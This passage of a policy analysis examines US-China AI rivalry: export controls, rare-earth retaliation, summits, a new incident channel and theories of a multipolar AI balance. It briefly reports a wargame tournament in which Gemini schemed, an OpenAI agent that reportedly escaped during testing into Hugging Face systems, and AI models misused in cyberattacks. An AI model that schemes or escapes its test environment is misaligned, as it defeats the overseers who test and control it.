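In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of measure. The group that knew less wanted more diplomatic contact to reduce its uncertainty. CSIS concluded that ignorance about a rival's AI made escalation more likely only after fighting had begun.

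This is mild evidence against the idea that AI makes people reckless as soon as a crisis starts. But with only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If the groups had 14 and 15 members, the shares choosing a given response would have had to differ by about 36 percentage points to be statistically significant. The players were also considering AI that helps people make decisions. They might have reacted differently to a rival about to build superintelligence.

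A much larger wargame experiment, with 580 players in 115 teams, studied cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems. Fear of weaknesses in their own systems gave players little immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that had access to the enemy's system and were overconfident about what they could do with it. If AI had a similar effect, the country with the better cyber tools might be more dangerous in a crisis than the country that feared them.

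Researchers can also have AI models play against each other, which makes thousands of runs practical. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human might, GPT tended to be too optimistic and Gemini schemed. The choice of model could therefore change the result, even with a large number of runs.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame run with language models should inform policy unless its organisers can show, with evidence that others can check, that it is safe to rely on. One worry is that the same kind of system may both choose a country's moves and decide their results. Human facilitators have similar power over the outcome, as the Paris players discovered, but a model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of games.

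## Have the two governments shown restraint or escalated?

Since October 2022, nearly all the steps by Washington and Beijing that changed what companies may buy or sell have been hostile. Their cooperative steps have mostly produced statements, meetings and a promised channel for reporting accidents.

### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The US export controls of October 2022 required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of them.

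The Biden administration closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400. In December 2024 the administration restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need and put 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on its export blacklist. A month later, just before leaving office, it announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

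Policy has gone back and forth under Trump. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports in May and allowed H20 sales again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has a total processing performance of about 15,800, in return for 25% of the revenue. The terms published in January 2026 let exporters send China at most half as many H200s as they sell to American customers, and independent laboratories must test the chips first.

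In the latest change to the controls, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new measures extend to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Export controls were designed for goods that cross a border, so a Chinese developer could train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without importing any. The House of Representatives had voted in January to close the same gap. Enforcement will be difficult because a data centre's owner may not know who is behind a customer's account.

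### China's counter-measures

China at first responded on a smaller scale. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker. That August it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. When the United States restricted exports of AI memory chips to China in December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States the next day, though it suspended the ban a year later.

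China's rare-earth licences of 2025 did far more damage and led to the truce that autumn. The White House said China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but China had announced only a suspension of its newest controls and kept the licences it had introduced in April. In May 2026 the United States was still raising shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and the South Korean news site fnnews (2026) reported that the two sides had reached no specific agreement on them.

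China has also turned down American chips that it is allowed to buy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A year later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. This policy leaves Chinese developers with less compute in the short term, in exchange for reducing China's dependence on American chips.

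China can also forbid companies to comply with American rules. In spring 2026, when the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If China did the same with the chip rules, a data-centre company with customers in both countries would have to break one country's law.

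### Accusations of copying, spying and hacking

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. According to Axios, a White House memo that spring went further, accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Distillation breaks a company's terms of service, but it differs from stealing the model itself, and its legal status is less clear.

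Ordinary espionage is easier to prove. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A later case is only an allegation. Before the November summit, newspapers reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. Bessent said the matter did not come up when Trump met Xi.

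The two governments also accuse each other of hacking. In February 2024 American agencies said Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies to prepare to disrupt their services in a crisis. China denied this. In October 2025 China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The next month Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

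None of these reported operations was an attempt to destroy a rival's AI project. The access to energy and water companies comes closest to the preparations for sabotage that supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction describe, but it threatened much more of American life than AI.

### Military use

The American armed forces have moved quickly to adopt commercial AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials said they had no plans for such uses but would not let a supplier decide how the military could use AI.

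The Chinese army is buying commercial AI too. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI, according to Reuters. A parade in Beijing that September included unmanned aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. It is hard to tell from parades and sales brochures how many such systems work or how much freedom they have in combat.

Both governments passed up an easy opportunity to show restraint in February 2026. At an international conference on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration that humans should remain responsible for AI weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed, although both had supported a similar text in 2023.

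### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in the state newspaper China Daily that both sides called the meeting "constructive". The Chinese officials also complained about American restrictions, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan notes that in 2026 Chinese officials used similar language about AI in general.

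The statement is narrower than it seems, because a government could keep to it and still use AI to detect missiles, assess the threat and recommend a response. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to react, a human would still make the decision, but almost all of the information behind it would come from the AI system. The 2022 American nuclear policy was broader because it also required human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

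CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks the two countries should agree on red lines instead. That would require them to discuss which tasks AI performs in systems that both keep secret. They did not attempt that discussion after the Lima meeting, and formal talks on AI stopped for about two years.

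### The 2026 summits

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Bessent's stated aim was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. This was an easy place to start because neither government would have to give up anything it might use against the other.

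Beijing probably had other reasons to want a calmer relationship. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's position in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government then published:

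| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | exchange views on "risks and benefits" | exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that negotiators must have agreed on most of the wording. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference does little harm as long as both terms mean AI in general, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally could decide that an accident with an ordinary military program fell outside the channel.

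A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. Tsinghua CISS mentions a possible example, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No Chinese organisation was the target. If Washington reported such cases anyway, Beijing would get early warning of dangers but would also learn about the abilities and weaknesses of American models.

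The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from growing. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

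### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

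The difference between the two versions matters because it could affect which weapons are restricted. Many warships carry automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react. A rule about "any military decisions" might restrict those guns, but a rule about launching a "major military operation" would not restrict them or most battlefield drones. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a commander approves every target, or that a commander approves an operation once and lets machines choose the targets for a week.

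Beijing's published account doesn't settle the question. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence about AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September. The Shenzhen report does not mention military AI, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

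The evidence for the military understanding rests on Bessent's account. He attended the summit and had little reason to invent it, and it fits what Xi says in public. But Chinese commanders have no published order to follow, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposites. Trump's position is compatible with the "joint guardrails" he announced after meeting Xi, since he could accept a deal with China and still reject rules written by many countries. But it conflicts with China's wish to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

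It is unclear whether the new AI dialogue met in November as planned. The Straits Times reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions no separate session, and the English-language press does not appear to have reported one. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Tsinghua CISS warned that Beijing had not publicly set out its aims for the dialogue, leaving the Americans to propose much of the agenda.

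Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day. Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026) describes a short joint statement that did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. EconoTimes reports that the three leaders pledged to talk about nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement.

### Which steps bind anyone, and what have they cost?

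A promise is better evidence of restraint if others could see it being broken or if keeping it requires a major sacrifice. By that standard, the two governments' hostile measures are much more substantial than their cooperative ones.

| Step | Does it bind? | Can the other side check it? | What has it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Yes, companies must obey | Yes, the rules are public | Sales for American firms and compute for Chinese ones |
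| Chinese rare-earth licences | Yes, exporters must obey | Yes, buyers notice delays | Stopped production lines abroad and lost Chinese sales |
| Trade truce of 2025 | Only politically | Largely, but licence delays are hard to interpret | Each side gave up some pressure |
| H200 licences | No, Washington can stop issuing them | Yes, through orders and deliveries | Little of the American lead, since China has ordered few |
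| Nuclear statement of 2024 | No | No | Nothing visible |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | No | Only whether officials meet and reply | Officials' time |
| Shenzhen understanding | No, and there is no published joint text | No | Nothing visible |

The trade truce is the best example of restraint in the table, although it is mostly about trade. Each government had found a way to hurt the other, and each stopped using part of it once the other did the same. But the truce only returned the two countries to roughly where they had been a few months earlier, and it did not undo the chip controls of 2022 and 2023.

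The statements on human control required almost no sacrifice, because neither government is known to want a machine that starts wars by itself. They could still be useful, since officers who want to keep people in charge of a weapon can cite their president's promise, and future negotiators can start from wording both sides have accepted. But the statements are weak evidence of intentions, because a government that meant to break such a promise would have made it just as readily.

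### Are the chip sales restraint or commerce?

The Trump administration has let China buy better chips than Biden would have allowed, on terms that fit a commercial motive better than an attempt to calm a frightened rival. The American government takes a quarter of the revenue, and China did not have to promise anything about AI safety or military use. The sales also suit David Sacks's goal of winning customers for American technology. Bessent presented the limit on sales as a show of toughness, saying Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling anything more advanced than the H200. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* notes that Washington had not agreed to loosen controls on the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia design.

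The same article describes a proposal by Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, to loosen the controls on chip sales in exchange for a pact on AI safety. This would turn the sales into real restraint, because each side would give up something it values. Anthropic argues for stricter controls alongside deeper talks on safety. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, replies that a strategy that portrays Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make those talks harder.

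A practical weakness of Mallaby's trade is that American officials can stop issuing licences if China breaks a safety pact, but they can't take back chips already delivered. Limiting deliveries each year would reduce this problem, as long as China still wanted the chips. China has ordered few H200s, which suggests that Beijing may no longer value American chips enough to make concessions for them.

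Whatever the motive, the sales have probably done little to narrow the gap in compute, since China was reluctant to buy the chips. The November rules may even have widened it, because they restricted Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which they had been doing.

### Controls and talks in the same week

The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on a Monday, and Trump met Xi that Thursday. On Friday, Bessent praised the military understanding but said American laboratories must stay ahead. He said their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction between these positions because he thought the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

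Keeping the two subjects apart allows the talks to continue during a dispute. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan. In November 2026, by contrast, Xi met Trump three days after new chip controls and still called for cooperation on AI. The meeting is some evidence that both leaders want to prevent an accident even while they compete. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test the relationship.

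The AI talks leave out what each side fears most. China worries about being held back, but the talks do not cover chip controls. The United States worries about losing its lead, and neither government has offered to limit data centres, delay a model or keep AI out of AI research. Neither has agreed to slow down in any way, so in the terms of the game-theoretic models, both are still on the faster course.

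On the whole, the two governments have escalated their economic contest and shown some caution about war. They have placed increasingly severe restrictions on each other's supplies, pausing when the damage became too great. Despite four years of controls and many accusations, neither is known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects or threatened to do so. That is restraint, but both would have been cautious anyway because they have nuclear weapons and neither has yet seen the other about to win.

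Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reports about the meeting focus on trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country. In September the two leaders endorsed an extension of the trade deal their negotiators had worked out in Kuala Lumpur in 2025, according to Xinhua, but in November AsiaOne still described the fate of the tariff truce as undecided. If the truce collapsed, both governments could bring back the measures they suspended in 2025. A renewed trade war could then end the AI dialogue, which has not yet produced any rules.

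## Is a stable balance among several AI powers forming?

Even if the trade truce and the AI dialogue both collapsed, the United States and China might be fairly safe as long as neither could get far enough ahead to dominate the other. A stable balance would require that no country could impose its will on the rest, that several could resist if one tried, and that their leaders knew this, because mistaken fear can also start a war.

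A country can resist conquest without having the best AI. France has no AI models that rival the leading American ones, but its submarines carry enough nuclear weapons to make conquering it extremely dangerous.

### Are two powers safer than many?

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that wars should become rarer and milder as the number of powers grows, an idea they described as widely accepted. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, summarises their two reasons. First, when there are many powers, an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, so lasting hatred is less likely. Second, a government with several rivals can't give any of them its full attention, which slows arms races.

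The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), which compares two crises. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary so badly that it had to follow its ally into war. In 1956 the United States could force Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt because it didn't depend on them for its safety. Waltz thought governments in a world of many powers tend to miscalculate, while two dominant powers tend to overreact to each other. He considered overreaction the lesser evil, since at worst it wastes money on weapons and leads to limited wars.

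Simple arithmetic helps compare the two arguments. A group of *n* powers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relationships, and each power can give each rival an average of 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention. Two powers therefore have one relationship, while five have ten and can each give a rival an average of a quarter of their attention. Suppose each relationship carries a 2% chance of war in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one war that year is then 2% with two powers and about 18% with five. If divided attention cut the risk in each relationship to a quarter of that level, or 0.5%, five powers would still face a risk of about 5%.

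Deutsch and Singer's argument is strongest if dividing attention among several rivals makes some wars almost impossible. They thought a country might need to give a rival a minimum share of its attention before it would fight. But governments don't divide their attention evenly, and American officials who work on AI worry about China far more than about anyone else.

Wayman argued that the two sides meant different things by a world of two powers. Two countries can hold most of the power while alliances stay loose, or many countries can share power but split into two hostile camps, as in the Second World War. In data from 1815 to 1965, wars were smaller when power was concentrated. Looser alliances were followed by less war in the twentieth century, but the opposite seemed true in the nineteenth. The clearest twentieth-century result, a correlation of −0.56, accounts for only about 31% of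 the variation and is based on about a dozen five-year periods. Wayman concluded that the safest combination was two strong powers with many friendly ties between their camps.

None of this research applies neatly to AI. Deutsch and Singer wrote in a footnote that their argument left out radical changes in how effective weapons are, which is what people fear from superintelligence. Waltz thought the superpowers were safer because they had few economic ties, whereas the United States and China can stop each other's production lines. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (Waltz, 2000) added that the more powers there are, the harder it is to judge who is stronger. AI makes that judgment even harder, because outsiders can't test a model that a laboratory keeps to itself.

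### Power that can be copied

Deutsch, Singer and Waltz were mostly thinking of strength that a country has to build for itself, such as a nuclear arsenal. But a government can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, and the developer still has the original. Anyone can also test a published model, so rival officials can find out what it can do without spying.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the American and Chinese governments as spreading their own technology among friendly countries while restricting what they supply to rivals. Open models complicate this policy because neither government can control copies held abroad. An open model may help a country defend itself, but it also makes it easier for foreigners to stop buying that country's other products.

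Like theft, copying narrows the gap between countries only temporarily, and only for countries with enough chips. Copies also reach people outside government. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger from AGI is that individuals and small groups could obtain weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. A balance among governments would do little to deter such people.

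### Chinese models in American products

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

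The chairmen compare this with the Chinese network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be even harder to remove, because a company can rename a model, adapt it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

The comparison exaggerates the danger of Beijing cutting off American users, who could keep running the models they had already downloaded. China's leverage would come from withholding the next model, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced ones. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

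Chinese models are also spreading through science. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used a single family of AI models. Among the 2026 papers that used an open-weight family, 61% used a Chinese one, and 83% of these used Alibaba's Qwen. But Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to use Chinese models, so the 61% overstates how much foreign scientists rely on them.

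The chairmen also report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, released by September, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap still leaves the United States ahead, but Zhipu's open release made this ability available to everyone. The report says a user could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

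Congress may try to give other countries an American alternative to Chinese open-source models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Countries that could choose between good free models from both powers would have less to fear from either.

### Who owns the chips?

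Compute is much less evenly spread. Colin Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, which leaves roughly 20% for everyone else. Waltz expected states to pool their strength against a country that became too strong. By Kahl's estimate, even a coalition of China and the rest of the world would have less than half as much compute as American firms.

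Other governments are trying to become AI powers by funding computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By late 2025 India had gathered about 38,000 chips for its national programme, while a single xAI site in Memphis had around 200,000. Europe also has a serious model developer, the French company Mistral, in which the Dutch chipmaking-equipment company ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025.

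The Gulf states have more money and energy to spare. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach five gigawatts, enough to power about 3.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. But the chips need American export licences. That November Washington approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for an Emirati company and the same number for a Saudi one. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres have since shown that data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack.

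A few smaller countries have a stronger position because the industry cannot easily do without them. AI developers depend on Taiwan for its chip factories, on the Netherlands for ASML's chipmaking machines, on South Korea for most of the fast memory their chips need, and on Japan for most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to make the chips. In principle, these four could slow any country's bid for dominance.

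In practice they have mostly used this power to support the United States, by joining the controls on China. All four also depend on the United States for their security, and ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so the US government could block their export. Using a chokepoint also encourages others to get around it. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korean companies looked for other suppliers and began to make more at home.

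Rivals can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, and carmakers ran short of parts. Within weeks, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

### Could many countries deter a bid for dominance?

Some people want to build a balance deliberately. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes extending mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat to sabotage a bid for dominance, from two powers to many. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips at a few secure, remote sites and develop AI there for all its members. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, which pooled two industries in countries that had recently been at war.

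Members would keep ways to stop the organisation. A large enough minority, perhaps 30%, could remotely switch off the organisation's chips, and a state with suitable weapons could attack a site as a last resort. France, Britain and other European countries would start the coalition, then invite Canada, Japan and South Korea, and eventually the United States and China. The founders would offer a share of the benefits but warn that they might act against dangerous AI projects outside the scheme.

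The minority rule would make mistaken interventions less likely. Suppose ten countries each have a 3% chance a year of wrongly concluding that a project must be stopped. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of a mistaken intervention would be about 26% a year. If three had to agree, it would be about 0.3%, assuming their mistakes were independent. Allies that share intelligence would often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher. Letting countries attack alone would also bring back much of the danger that the voting rule removes.

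Waltz's theory also suggests the opposite problem, in which many countries face the same threat and each can hope that another will deal with it. France might rely on China to respond to a dangerous American project, while China waits for an American ally to object.

The plan is weakest in its leverage over the United States, whose companies would have to hand over most of the chips. European governments rely on American forces for their defence, and Britain's nuclear missiles come from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so a British threat to attack American data centres would be hard to believe. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that leaders may be unwilling to enforce limits on AI by military means, but adds that those worried enough to restrain their own projects would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules. It also says that agreements will become harder to reach as AI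 development spreads, because there will be more governments to satisfy.

A less violent option is to build the guarantees into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure hardware that could make AI chips follow agreed rules. States could use it to promise that AI would not significantly change the balance of power among them. A more modest promise would let the balance shift but rule out AI projects that threatened another country's sovereignty, particularly its nuclear deterrent. This promise seems more realistic because the United States could keep its economic lead. But someone would still have to translate "threatens a nuclear deterrent" into rules a chip can apply, and China would have to trust hardware that American companies probably designed.

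### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

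Burnham announced this on 30 November, when he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December.

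The compact could contribute to a balance mainly by making governments better informed. If independent testers could examine unreleased models and share what they found, a Chinese planner would have less reason to imagine the worst. The compact would not, however, limit anyone's compute or stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

Britain's expertise in testing is its best source of influence. Burnham is offering the institute's help to other countries, many of which have nothing comparable. He is pitching Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but Beijing may not see it that way. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany are closely integrated with American AI research but not with Chinese research. China is also setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation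 Organization in Shanghai, which could compete for members with the British plan.

The United States and China could easily accept the compact's central principle, that humans must keep control of AI, because both have already said much the same. They would find the provisions on inspection and disclosure harder to accept. The G20 works by consensus and cannot punish a country that breaks its commitments, and Trump has spoken against global AI regulation. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

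Other countries could cooperate on AI without the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing interest in this among middle powers. They could agree on common tests and refuse to buy models that failed them, although they might then have to do without the best AI. Britain would also be asking others for commitments it has not yet written into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first.

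### One power, two or many?

The United States is the only leading power in compute, with China a distant second. Countries that control chokepoints can obstruct others but cannot replace American chips and data centres with their own. China's position would improve if it learned to make advanced chips in large numbers.

Judged by released models, there are two AI powers. The United States leads, but China is only months behind, and China's open-weight models give every other country a fallback. If unreleased models count, the world may be closer to having one AI power, since American companies reportedly have systems far stronger than anything they sell. Outsiders can't tell how much stronger these systems are, so even if a balance exists, governments may not know it.

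Many countries have adopted AI, and which one leads in adoption varies by industry. A Korean bank or an Indian hospital can use AI well without owning a leading laboratory. Adoption makes countries richer and harder to dominate economically, but gives them little say over what the leading laboratories build next.

For now, nuclear weapons are still the main protection against domination, and the gap between American and Chinese models is too small to threaten them. The pattern of friendships between countries is less settled. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips has ties to both powers, which is close to the combination Wayman thought safest. But G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, removed Chinese equipment from its systems to keep its access to American technology. If more countries have to choose between the two powers, the world will have two camps with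 very unequal amounts of compute.
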